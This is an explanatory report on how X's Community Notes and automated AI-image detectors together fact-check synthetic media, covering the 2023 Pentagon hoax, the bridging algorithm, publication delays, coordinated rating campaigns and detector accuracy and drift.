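# Combining community notes and automated detection to fact-check synthetic media

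## What is being combined, and what would it mean to keep pace?

Social media platforms have two main ways of correcting posts that mislead with synthetic media, meaning images, video or audio made wholly or mostly by a generative AI model. In crowdsourced fact-checking, volunteers write short corrections, other volunteers rate them, and the platform shows the ones that win broad agreement. In automated detection, software estimates how likely it is that an AI model produced a file. Both methods miss a great deal, so researchers and platforms have looked for ways to combine them. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied five years of volunteer corrections on X (formerly Twitter) and concluded that the problem calls for community monitoring and automated fact-checking together.

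### The Pentagon image

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter users began sharing a picture of dark smoke beside a large white building, with captions claiming an explosion at the Pentagon, the US military headquarters near Washington. There had been no explosion. The picture first appeared on Facebook, then spread through Twitter accounts with millions of followers, including the Russian state broadcaster RT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). Many of the accounts had blue checks, which Twitter had recently started to sell, and one impersonated Bloomberg News, as Michigan Public reported in *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023). One account posted the claim at 10:06 a.m., and by 10:10 the US stock market had fallen 0.26 percent, according to The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral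 on Twitter*. The market soon recovered. The county fire department posted its denial just before 10:30, as Kertscher of the fact-checking site PolitiFact noted.

Some users had raised doubts before any official spoke. Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, pointed to a fence that ran into the crowd barriers, and to the lack of any other photographs or witnesses. A detector was less helpful. Thompson (2023), in *Fact Check*, ran two nearly identical copies of the picture through a commercial tool from the company Hive that same day. The tool rated one copy 25.7 percent likely to be AI-generated and the other 89.5 percent. Thompson took the higher score as confirmation and the lower one as a false negative. That is reasonable only because other evidence had already shown the picture was fake, and someone who tested only the first copy would have been wrongly reassured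 that it was real.

Twitter already had Community Notes, a volunteer system launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch, but each note applied to a single post, and the hoax was on many. One post went up at 10:07 a.m. Eastern time, according to the timestamp encoded in its identifier. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) shows that a volunteer wrote a note on it an hour later, and that the note reached Helpful status, which it needed before all users could see it, at 2:38 p.m. Another account had posted the same hoax six seconds after the first. That post needed its own note, which a volunteer wrote at 1:09 p.m. and which became Helpful only at 5:39 the next morning, according to Birdwatch Archive. A note on a third post linked to four news organisations but still had the status Needs More Ratings nearly six days after its author wrote it, according to another entry in the archive. The market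 had dipped and recovered hours before any of these notes could have reached an ordinary user.

On 30 May, eight days after the hoax, Twitter began a pilot called Notes on Media. Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* explained that contributors could mark a note as being about an image, and Twitter would show the note on every post its system recognised as containing that image. Gizmodo reported that the pilot covered only posts with a single image, that only contributors with a good record of helpful notes could use it, and that Twitter had set the matching to "err on the side of precision", so it would miss some copies of an image. Social Media Today reported that video matching followed in September 2023.

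Image matching is a form of automation that recognises copies of a picture, but it does not detect whether the picture is synthetic. A person has already decided what is wrong with the picture, and the software applies that decision to other posts. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a more cautious version, in which contributors must also agree that a note belongs on the identical or nearly identical posts.

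### Synthetic, edited and miscaptioned media

Experts agreed that the Pentagon picture was synthetic. A later example is a video of lightning striking a plume of smoke, which an X account posted on 22 June 2025, after the US attack on Iran. The caption presented the lightning as proof of a nuclear explosion. PolitiFact traced the clip to a YouTube channel that had uploaded it four days earlier with the caption "ai video".

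Edited media start from an authentic file that someone then alters. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026), a study of how misleading posts pair images with text, notes that earlier researchers included doctored news headlines in this group, where a false headline is placed on a real page. Miscaptioned media are authentic, unaltered images or video presented with a false time, place or event. *Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pictures from unrelated incidents that circulated during the Covid-19 pandemic as "doctors collapsing after vaccination".

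A detector can in principle settle whether the lightning video is synthetic. Whether it can catch the doctored headline depends on how the image was altered, since a person with ordinary editing software can replace a line of text without a generative model and leave most of the pixels authentic. A detector cannot help with the collapsing doctors, because the photographs are authentic. A perfect detector would report this, and a reader might well take the result as support for the caption. Sagar and colleagues distinguish whether someone manipulated the image, which detectors address, from whether the claim is true, which a fact-checker needs to know.

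Miscaptioning is more common than editing or AI generation, at least among the posts that volunteers pick out. Chrysidis and colleagues sorted about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts from X, using keywords and a vision-language model (a general AI model that takes images and text). Of the images, 60.2 percent were miscaptioned, 23.3 percent edited and 16.3 percent AI-generated. Of the videos, 75.6 percent were miscaptioned, 9.3 percent edited and 12.8 percent AI-generated. The labels are rough, though they matched a manual check of 600 pairs 87 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the category. On these figures, even a flawless detector of synthetic images would not help with about five in six of the images that drew a note. The proportion will differ by subject, since Borenstein and colleagues found AI-generated content especially prevalent in misinformation about technology and science.

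Conversely, plenty of synthetic media mislead nobody. Gizmodo observed that most of the AI images that had gone viral before the Pentagon hoax were fairly clearly parody or satire. Some people also mislead by dismissing a genuine photograph as fake, which one of the classifications reviewed by Borenstein and colleagues treats as a separate category. If a detector wrongly flagged the photograph, they could cite the result as evidence.

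### The crowd, the detector and the provenance signal

*Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the crowd component with a simple model. Users create posts, contributors write notes about them, other contributors rate the notes, and the platform displays the notes judged helpful beside the posts, which stay up. X requires helpful ratings from people with "different points of view", which it identifies with a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours agreement between people who usually disagree. YouTube announced a similar system in 2024, and Meta and TikTok followed in 2025. In all of these systems, notes give readers a reason, usually with a link. For example, a note might explain that the building in an image is not the Pentagon and link to the fire department's statement.

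A detector gives each file a score, and whoever runs it picks the threshold above which files are flagged. A lower threshold catches more synthetic files but also wrongly flags more authentic ones. Some detectors are specialised models trained only for this task, often on the faint statistical traces that generators leave in pixels. Others are vision-language models that a user asks whether an image looks generated. In both cases, the score applies only to the file and not to its caption.

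A third source of information is provenance signals, which are metadata or watermarks added when a file is made to record how it was made. *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion* (Saliba, 2023) described the main industry scheme, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or image generator attaches signed data about when, where and how it produced the file, and editing software adds a record of later changes such as cropping. When a file has such a signal and the platform displays it, nobody has to guess from the pixels how the file was made. A missing signal proves little, because most cameras and many generators don't add one and a screenshot discards metadata. A valid signal doesn't show that the caption is accurate, although a recorded date and place can expose a miscaptioned photograph in a way that no detector can.

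### Where people come in

People can take part at four points. The least demanding is reporting a suspicious post, since the reporter does not have to know what is wrong with the picture. Meta explains that anyone can request a note on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and contributors then decide whether to write one.

Whoever writes the correction does have to know, or find someone who does. Both Pentagon notes that became Helpful linked to the same article from the news site Insider, and one added the fire department's denial. The volunteers contributed by bringing existing reporting to the place where people were seeing the hoax.

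By late 2025 X was also letting automated accounts propose notes, so volunteers now judge drafts written by machines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes these AI note writers as an addition to human writers, with people still rating the notes. Unlike a detector, an AI note writer may draft a note on a fake photograph entirely from news reports, without analyzing the image.

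Hard cases need an expert. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, point out that the information needed to check a claim is often not online, so someone has to contact a specialist or a witness. They add that crowds tend to rely on professional fact-checkers' work in such cases. In the Pentagon case, 9News reported that Siwei Lyu, who directs a media forensics laboratory in Buffalo, ran the picture through the lab's algorithm and then pointed out windows that no real building would have. An expert can weigh a score against other evidence, which a volunteer with only the score cannot easily do. But experts are scarce. Augenstein and colleagues report 439 independent fact-checking projects worldwide in May 2024.

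### Counting a detector's errors

A detector's true positive rate is the share of synthetic items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of authentic items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are synthetic. The base rate is the share of all items in the stream being checked that are synthetic, and it does not depend on the detector.

Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 55 percent and a false positive rate of 15 percent, close to what Chrysidis and colleagues measured for the most accurate of six systems on images from X. The table shows its results on 10,000 images at two base rates.

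| | Half are synthetic | One in twenty is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, flagged | 2,750 | 275 |
| Synthetic, missed | 2,250 | 225 |
| Authentic, wrongly flagged | 750 | 1,425 |
| Authentic, passed | 4,250 | 8,075 |
| Precision | 79% | 16% |

The detector is identical in both columns. Precision collapses because there are so many more authentic images to be wrong about. With b for the base rate, the relation is:

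precision = (b × true positive rate) / (b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

If one item in a hundred is synthetic, precision falls below 4 percent. Chrysidis and colleagues used a test set that was half synthetic and half authentic, as is common, but precision on such a set is a poor guide to how the software would do on an ordinary feed.

The formula also suggests having people pick out suspicious posts before the detector runs, because the base rate is higher among those posts and a flag is more likely to be right. Among images on X that had already drawn a note, 16.3 percent were AI-generated. At that base rate, the same detector's flags would be right about 42 percent of the time, counting edited images as authentic. That is still too low for automatic labelling, but it might be good enough to help volunteers choose which images to check.

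### Four measures of keeping pace

A combined system keeps pace if it does not lose ground on four measures while generators improve and their output grows.

Coverage is the share of misleading synthetic media that a correction reaches. Nobody has a full list of such media, so researchers instead use posts that fact-checkers have already debunked, whatever kind of media they contain. ProPublica did this for the first weeks of the Israel–Hamas war in 2023. About 80 percent of 2,000 debunked posts had no note, and more than 80 of the 200 claims behind them never received one on any post. Some images had a note on one post and none on another, even after X said it had improved its matching. Coverage is therefore higher when counted by claim than by post, and studies that use different units are hard to compare.

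Delay is the time from posting until ordinary users can see the correction. It includes waiting for someone to write a note and then for raters. On the first Pentagon post described above, the author took one hour and the raters three and a half. On the post that appeared six seconds later, the author took three hours and the raters sixteen and a half. Augenstein and colleagues cite an average delay of 15.5 hours for notes and attribute it to the requirement that raters agree across political lines. If that is right, using a machine to draft notes instantly would remove only the smaller part of the delay.

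Accuracy means the error rates in the table for a detector and the correctness of the text for a note. A note can be right that a post is false but wrong that the picture is AI-generated. Accuracy also trades off against the other measures. Twitter's cautious image matching kept notes off pictures they did not fit, but also missed some that they did fit. Showing notes after fewer ratings would cut the delay but let more bad ones through.

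Drift is the loss of a detector's accuracy as new generators produce material unlike its training data. Measuring it requires running the same detector on images from successive periods. Chrysidis and colleagues did this with six systems, and all six caught a smaller share of synthetic images from late 2025 than from early 2023. People who look for visual flaws have a similar problem. Waters had two reasons for doubting the Pentagon picture. One was that the fence ran into the barriers, a mistake typical of 2023 generators that a newer model might well avoid. The other was the lack of any second photograph of an explosion in a crowded city, which would still count against the picture unless hoaxers generated several.

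## How does a crowd decide which notes to show, and how well does it catch synthetic media?

For both Pentagon notes that became Helpful, most of the delay came from waiting for ratings rather than for someone to write the note. A plain vote count would probably have been quicker. Twitter first used something close to that in Birdwatch, which recommended a note once 84 percent of its ratings were helpful. Under that rule, a large enough group could push through a note that pleased only its own side. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the Twitter staff who replaced the rule, describes the bridging algorithm that X still uses at the core of the system.

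### From ratings to a score

A rater marks a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the software records this as 1, 0.5 or 0. It has no information about anyone's politics. It works out who tends to disagree with whom by fitting one equation to all the ratings in the system:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

The first term, μ, is a global mean that reflects how readily contributors overall rate notes as helpful. The rater term, i_u, is higher for a generous rater and lower for a strict one. The two f values are viewpoint factors, one for the rater and one for the note, each a single positive or negative number. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The note term, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint as fully as possible.

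The software looks for the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and real ratings plus two penalties: 0.15 times the squares of μ, i_u and i_n, and 0.03 times the squares of the viewpoint factors. Because the second penalty's weight is five times smaller, explaining a pattern by viewpoint, where viewpoint fits it, adds less to the total than explaining it by the other terms. When one camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, the viewpoint factors account for most of the pattern and the note term stays low. The note term rises only when people with different viewpoints rate the note more highly than the other terms predict.

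Only the note term counts towards Helpful status, since the other terms describe the raters or how well a note suits them. Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold at 0.40. Notes at −0.08 or below were rated Not Helpful, and notes in between stayed at Needs More Ratings. According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the 0.40 threshold still applies, but X now also requires the note's viewpoint factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and has added several smaller conditions. X refits the model every hour on about three million notes and 1.5 million raters. A note that passes waits briefly in a preview state before the public sees it, and its status can change until two weeks after it was written.

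In the 2022 version, the software fitted the equation twice. After the first fit, it gave each note a provisional status and compared that status with the early ratings, made before people could have known the outcome. It then dropped every rater who had matched the provisional status less than 66 percent of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes, and fitted the equation again. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings.

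Wojcik and colleagues tested the method by surveying 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. Republicans found the notes it selected about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes from the baseline methods, and Democrats found them about 3 points more helpful. The larger gain among Republicans is roughly what a bridging rule should produce if the older methods had favoured notes that appealed to Democrats.

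### Two notes on one picture

Suppose two contributors write notes on a synthetic picture of a politician. Note A calls the picture fake and mocks the politician's supporters. Note B links to the account that made the picture. Twenty people rate each note. For simplicity, assume that the global mean is 0.2, that all raters are equally generous, and that raters in one camp have a viewpoint factor of +1 and those in the other −1. The remaining step is to find the note term and viewpoint factor for each note, using penalties as heavy as those in X's current system.

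| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the first camp | 18 of 18 | 8 of 10 |
| Helpful ratings from the second camp | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of all ratings that are helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint factor | 0.55 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Under the old 84 percent rule, Twitter would have shown note A and held back note B. The bridging algorithm does the opposite. For note A, it needs only a small note term to predict a rating of 0.93 from the first camp (0.2 + 0.18 + 0.55) and −0.17 from the second (0.2 + 0.18 − 0.55), close to the actual ratings. Viewpoint doesn't explain note B's ratings, so the note term has to account for the whole result. The real system estimates the raters' values at the same time, from everything else they have rated.

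Note B only just passes, even though four in five raters on each side liked it. This is because the penalty pulls the note term towards zero, and the pull is strongest when ratings are few. Laprevotte shows that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine ghost ratings, each with a value of zero:

note term = average surplus × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of real ratings, and the average surplus is how far they exceed, on average, what the other terms predict. For note B the surplus is 0.6. With five ratings in the same proportions, its note term would be 0.21, and with ten it would be 0.32. It would cross the 0.40 threshold at about 18 ratings. A note with a surplus of 0.5 would need 36. A note therefore needs both a large enough surplus and enough ratings to pass, which protects against a handful of friends voting it through.

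Oddly, a mildly positive rating can also lower a note's score. If one more person rated note B "somewhat helpful", its score would fall from 0.414 to about 0.411, because that rating is above the global mean but too low to keep the average up. Laprevotte points out that such ratings can push a borderline note back below the threshold.

### What the crowd does with synthetic images and video

The most detailed evidence on how this works for images and video comes from CONVEX, a dataset that Chrysidis and colleagues built. They began with the 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026 whose writers had marked a post as misleading. They kept notes with words such as "photo" or "footage" and downloaded the posts and their media. Posts were excluded if X or the users who posted them had removed them. This left 66,135 image pairs and 86,131 video pairs, each made up of one note and the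 post it is about.

Two methods then labelled each pair. One searched the note for phrases such as "AI-generated", "photoshopped" or "reused photo". The other used the vision-language model Gemma 3 to analyse the post, its media and the note. If the two labels disagreed, the model labelled the pair again with the keyword label as an extra input, and the majority of the three labels was used. In the manual check mentioned earlier, the researchers agreed with 91 percent of the AI-generated labels for images and 87 percent for video.

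Both methods rely on the note, so the label depends partly on what its contributor believed. If a contributor wrongly called a real photograph AI-generated, CONVEX may well count it as synthetic. The figures below are best read as describing media that contributors believed was synthetic, and most of it probably was.

The next table compares how the crowd handled miscaptioned and AI-generated media. In it, a note has a verdict if its status changed from "Needs More Ratings" to "Helpful" or "Not Helpful."

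| | Miscaptioned images | AI-generated images | Miscaptioned video | AI-generated video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median hours to first note | 9.4 | 11.7 | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| Notes per post | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.85 | 1.61 |
| Posts with at least one verdict | 28.4% | 30.5% | 29.5% | 36.2% |
| "Helpful" share, as published | 66.8% | 69.4% | 71.1% | 81.4% |
| Over-representation among viral posts | 0.91 | 1.56 | 0.97 | 1.25 |

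Contributors took about two hours longer to write the first note on AI-generated media. Once a note existed, raters were more likely to reach a verdict, but the difference is clear only for video. For images, the rate was 30.5 percent for AI-generated pictures and 30.4 percent for edited ones.

Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that synthetic media still contain visible flaws that show they are synthetic once someone points them out, and that notes increasingly cite verification tools that raters accept. Their counts give the second idea some support. About one in ten notes on AI-generated images, and one in eight on AI-generated video, name an AI system. Sometimes this is the suspected generator, such as Sora, but often the name appears in a link to a reply from a chatbot, such as Grok or ChatGPT, that the contributor offers as evidence. Part of the crowd's apparent judgment therefore already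 comes from chatbots, and its quality depends on how well they recognise synthetic images.

The "Helpful" row almost certainly shows the percentage of notes with a verdict that were rated Helpful. Chrysidis and colleagues describe it as the share of notes rated Helpful, but it can't be a share of all notes. For every 100 posts with AI-generated video, there are 161 notes, and about 64 of the posts have no note with a verdict. Those 64 posts have at least 64 notes, so at most 97 of the 161 notes, or 60 percent, could be Helpful, but the published figure is 81.4 percent. Figures for all notes on X also fit this reading. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, found that 8.3 percent of notes ended as Helpful and 87.7 percent as Needs More Ratings, which leaves about 4 percent as Not Helpful. That makes Helpful notes about two-thirds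 of all verdicts, close to most of the figures in the table.

Multiplying the two rows suggests that the public saw a correction on about 29 percent of the posts with AI-generated video that had drawn a note, and about 21 percent each for AI-generated images and miscaptioned video. These estimates are rough because they treat each post as having a single verdict, but they are far below the 81 percent that a reader could easily take from the paper.

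The last row shows virality. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1 percent for that month. They divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts in the dataset. AI-generated images averaged 1.56, so their share of viral posts was, on average, about one and a half times their share of all posts. The top 1 percent in a single month is a small group and the ratio varies, but it stayed above 1 in most months. Much of the engagement with AI-generated images was likes, while miscaptioned posts drew relatively more replies and reposts.

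### The fakes that nobody recognised

A second study found a much lower share of synthetic media than the 16 percent of images and 13 percent of videos in CONVEX. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) collected 91,452 posts that had a Helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to check whether each note referred to AI-generated content. It identified 4,577 posts, which they report as 5.06 percent (the division comes to 5.0).

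Most of the gap between this and CONVEX comes from what each study counted. Drolsbach and Pröllochs included posts about text claims, which CONVEX left out. Their data also ends a year earlier, and about half of CONVEX's 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 are from 2025.

The 5 percent estimate is also less certain than it looks. Three research assistants checked 400 of the posts by hand. They agreed with the model on 75 percent of the posts it had labeled AI-generated, but also judged 22 percent of the other posts to be AI-generated. Their agreement with each other was "fair" by convention, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.322, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If their judgments were all correct, about a quarter of all 91,452 posts would be AI-generated. That is surely too high, because people who agree so little must be making many mistakes, and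 even a modest rate of false positives among the 95 percent of posts the model did not label AI-generated would add many posts to the total. But the true share could still be well above 5 percent. The assistants' disagreement also shows how hard it is to tell whether a post contains synthetic media, even with an explanatory note alongside it.

A more serious limitation is that both datasets contain only fakes that somebody recognised. A synthetic photograph that fooled everyone drew no note identifying it, so neither study could count it as synthetic. Drolsbach and Pröllochs acknowledge this limitation in their own data, and their filter is the stricter of the two because raters also had to agree. Nobody can calculate the crowd's true positive rate from these sources, because they give the number of synthetic posts that contributors caught but not the number they missed.

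This affects the other findings too. The median of 11.3 hours to a first note leaves out every synthetic video that never received one, so the typical wait is longer, and if more than half never received one, there is no median. Selection may also explain part of the virality result. A miscaptioned photograph may be easy to expose because anyone can search for the original, while a good synthetic image may have to pass thousands of people before one of them spots the flaw. If so, the synthetic images with notes would be mostly the widely seen ones, even if synthetic images in general spread no further than others. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found a similar pattern after adjusting for the size and age of the account and the type of media. AI-generated posts received 34 percent more likes and 11 percent more reposts, but the adjustment can't correct for posts that never entered the data.

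Chrysidis and colleagues found that the monthly number of notes on synthetic media rose after major generators became widely available, including OpenAI's GPT-4o image tool in spring 2025 and the Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 video models later that year. The rise could come from more synthetic posts or from people growing more suspicious after reading about a new generator, so the number of notes is not a reliable measure of how much synthetic media there is.

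Researchers could avoid this problem by starting with files whose origin is known independently of the notes, such as from a generator's watermark, and counting how many of the misleading ones received a note, but neither study did this.

### Notes that never appear

Even when a contributor recognises a fake, their note may never be shown. Fewer than one in ten of the 1.6 million notes that Mohammadi and colleagues examined, covering the first four years, ever appeared on a post. The share was slightly higher when counted by post, with 13.55 percent of posts that had at least one proposed note eventually getting a Helpful one. *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) reported on an analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which found that the share of English notes that X published fell from 9.5 percent in 2023 to 4.9 percent in early 2025,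 while the share of Spanish notes rose from 3.6 to 7.1 percent.

These numbers make the system look somewhat worse than it is, because some notes ought to fail. Mohammadi and colleagues sorted the English notes by purpose and put about 105,000 in a group made up mostly of arguments about the system itself, often that a post needs no note. Several people may also write notes on the same post when one is enough. According to Chopra, an account that seems to be a bot had submitted more than 43,000 notes on cryptocurrency scams by March 2025, and only 3.1 percent of them went live.

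But many good notes also fail, partly because of the nine ghost ratings. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had met every condition in the core algorithm except the 0.40 threshold. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Such notes are labeled Needs More Ratings, but many never get more. Among those at least 180 days old, 44 percent received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69 percent received none after the third.

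Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They ran X's code on simulated raters and notes, so they knew which notes should appear. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm held back only 1.3 percent of the helpful ones. With a realistic number of ratings per note, it held back more than 40 percent in every condition they tried, even though all the raters were honest. They changed some other settings between the two tests, so scarce ratings may not explain the whole difference.

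Wojcik and colleagues deliberately chose precision over completeness, because a bad note shown to millions of people would damage trust in the whole system. The notes that do appear seem to be usually sound. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about Covid-19 vaccines accurate.

In late 2025, X added a second scoring model to publish some of the notes with few ratings that the core algorithm had left unpublished. Laprevotte instead proposes publishing a note if its ratings are stronger on every measure than those of several notes that X has already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have published 35,945 notes that X did not, and missed about a quarter of the notes that X did publish. A broad sample of raters found these two groups about equally helpful. For notes that both would publish, the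 rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster, a small gain compared with the 26-hour average delay that Mohammadi and colleagues report.

### When one side won't agree

Other notes get plenty of ratings and still do not appear. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, X users claimed that an update of 24,000 votes included none for the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press feed had updated the totals for one group of candidates about a minute before those for Pratt's group, and someone took a screenshot in between. PolitiFact (2026) rated the claim false, as did a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration.

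DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Together the posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, most with links to sources such as the county's results. None of the 60 reached Helpful status. A tool that separates deadlocked notes from neglected ones classified nearly all of them as deadlocked.

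This can happen under the equation when raters in one camp believe the rumour and mark an accurate note as unhelpful. Their ratings then look just like those for note A in the example above, so the viewpoint factors account for the split and the note term stays low. The ratings give no way to distinguish a biased note from a true one that half the raters refuse to accept, and more ratings in the same proportions would not help.

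In an interview, *The Making of Community Notes*, the people who built the system argued that a note without agreement across the divide is of limited use because it would not change the minds of those who reject it. They added that people who disagree on most things can often accept a plainly factual note, for example that a video shows a bombing from two years earlier. The argument has some merit, but the Los Angeles notes were about as factual as a note can be. It also leaves out readers who had no view and would have learned from a correction.

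The outlook is better for synthetic media. DiResta lists AI-generated images, along with scams and miracle cures, among the subjects on which the system works very well, because no political camp has a stake in believing them. The higher rate of verdicts for AI-generated video in CONVEX fits that view, but that rate is an average, and a lot of synthetic media is not political. Drolsbach and Pröllochs classed 30 percent of their AI-generated posts as entertainment, against 17 percent of the others. A political camp would have a stake in believing a synthetic video of a ballot worker destroying votes, and there is no obvious reason why notes on it would do better than the notes about Pratt. In October, after building an AI note writer for election rumours, DiResta observed in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that well-supported corrections on intensely partisan subjects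 often never appear.

### A small core of authors, and organised raters

Community Notes depends on fewer people than the word "crowd" suggests. According to the news site Indicator, the top 1 percent of authors wrote almost a third of all Helpful notes in 2024, and the top 7.5 percent wrote half. Wikipedia also relies on a small core of editors, and concentration has some advantages here because spotting a synthetic image takes practice. Even prolific authors need other people to rate their notes before they are published, but Mohammadi and colleagues found that rating is heavily concentrated too.

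The greater worry is that the core may shrink. Indicator reported that 63 percent of authors who joined in the first half of 2023 were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44 percent of those who joined in the second half of 2024. To test whether rejection drives people away, the researchers compared authors whose first note scored just above 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it, assuming the notes were about equally good. Having the note published made an author 5 percent more likely to write another. This effect is small, so most of the decline must have other causes.

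Organised groups can also exploit the need for agreement. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could keep chosen notes from appearing by rating them down together. The simulations tested X's code with modelled raters, so the result depends on how the researchers modelled people's behaviour. People have tried this tactic on X itself. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to mark a note on one of the owner's X posts as unhelpful. The note had become Helpful about three hours after it was proposed, but about a day after the appeal it was back at Needs More Ratings. The timing suggests that the appeal had an effect, although scores also shift for ordinary reasons as more ratings arrive. The magazine's researchers found at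 least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

X's main defence is to score the raters. Its *Contributor Scores* explains that the system gives more weight to people who are good at predicting which notes others will find helpful, partly to make manipulation harder. Someone who keeps voting down notes that later become Helpful loses influence. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, this filter removed most bad raters while they were rare, but it stopped working once there were enough of them to change which notes became Helpful, because it scores raters by that same outcome.

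## How well do automated detectors work on images and video in circulation?

Contributors sometimes support a note with a chatbot's assessment of the picture. The value of such a note depends on how often the software is right. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 pictures from X. The most accurate was right 69.91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models from 2026 seem to raise fewer false alarms, but the best of them still misses about two in five synthetic images.

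### What detectors look for

Developers train a specialised detector on thousands of synthetic and authentic images, and it learns whatever features distinguish the two groups. Three of the six systems were of this type, and each used a different approach.

SPAI analyses spatial frequencies, which describe the mix of broad, smooth areas and fine detail in an image. It learns the usual mix in authentic photographs and treats a departure from it as a sign of generation. RINE uses the intermediate layers of a large general-purpose image model. The last layer mostly represents what the picture shows, while earlier layers keep more of the texture, where traces of generation tend to be. B-Free differs mainly in its training data. If a detector's synthetic examples are mostly portraits and its authentic ones mostly street scenes, it may learn to recognise portraits instead of signs of generation.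 B-Free trains on synthetic images generated from its authentic ones, so both groups show the same things.

Specialised detectors rely on fine detail, so they can catch a synthetic picture even when the scene is ordinary. But reposting destroys that detail, because platforms shrink and compress uploads. Many detectors then shrink or crop the file again to fit a fixed input size. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 232 political images, mostly from X, and found that about 87 percent had a resolution of only 720p or 480p.

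A vision-language model can also use general knowledge about the world to detect fakes. In the test by Chrysidis and colleagues, all three specialised detectors missed a picture of the pope with a rainbow flag, while all three vision-language models caught it, probably because the scene is so unlikely. The results were reversed for a picture of a figure meant to be Joe Biden in a plausible setting, which shows these models' weakness with fakes of things that could easily have happened. Compression affects them less than it affects specialised detectors, since the subject of a blurry image can still be recognisable. Lin and colleagues found that most vision-language models gave stable results after common forms of processing.

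Readers of provenance signals don't analyse the scene at all, only the marks that someone's camera or software added to the file.

### Six detectors on pictures from X

Chrysidis and colleagues built the synthetic half of the test from all 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that their CONVEX dataset classed as AI-generated. For the authentic half, they took an equal number of miscaptioned images from the same years. They used every detector as released, with no extra training. The vision-language models received only the image, without the post or the note, and had to answer "AI" or "real".

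| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 41.48% | 24.66% | 58.34% |
| RINE | 52.75% | 30.54% | 61.03% |
| B-Free | 52.72% | 27.81% | 62.42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.21% | 31.00% | 69.60% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.28% | 21.16% | 65.51% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.00% | 15.06% | 69.91% |

Gemma 3 and GPT-5-mini are almost equally accurate, but Gemma 3 catches more fakes and wrongly flags twice as many authentic photographs. That many false flags might be acceptable in a tool that suggests pictures for volunteers to check, but not in one that applies labels by itself.

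The Grok result matters because notes on images mention Grok more often than any other AI system. The tested version missed nearly half of the synthetic images and flagged about one in five authentic photographs as synthetic. Grok's replies on X may come from other versions or draw on a web search, so they could be more or less accurate. Still, a link to a chatbot's reply is weak evidence by itself.

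The researchers also split the images into six-month periods. The next table gives the true positive rates in the first and last periods for the four systems whose figures they report.

| | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.69% | 39.34% |
| B-Free | 70.66% | 41.73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.15% | 62.22% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.12% | 45.67% |

By late 2025, RINE's accuracy had fallen to 54.04 percent, barely better than guessing, and Gemma 3's had fallen from 75.44 to 65.38 percent. Drift is the likelier explanation, because the detectors' false positive rates stayed roughly level. Those rates would have fallen too if the detectors had just started flagging less content overall.

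### How far to trust the result

Some of the labels in CONVEX are wrong. In the manual check, the researchers disagreed with 9 percent of the AI-generated labels for images and 8 percent of the miscaptioned ones. In the worst case, all of those images belonged in the opposite half of the test. If they were also no easier or harder for the detectors than other images, GPT-5-mini's true positive rate would be about 59 percent and its false positive rate about 11 percent, for an accuracy of 74 percent instead of 70. Such label errors make the detectors look somewhat worse than they are, but don't change the overall conclusion. A manual check can't catch every error, though, because a confidently worded but mistaken note could have misled the researchers too.

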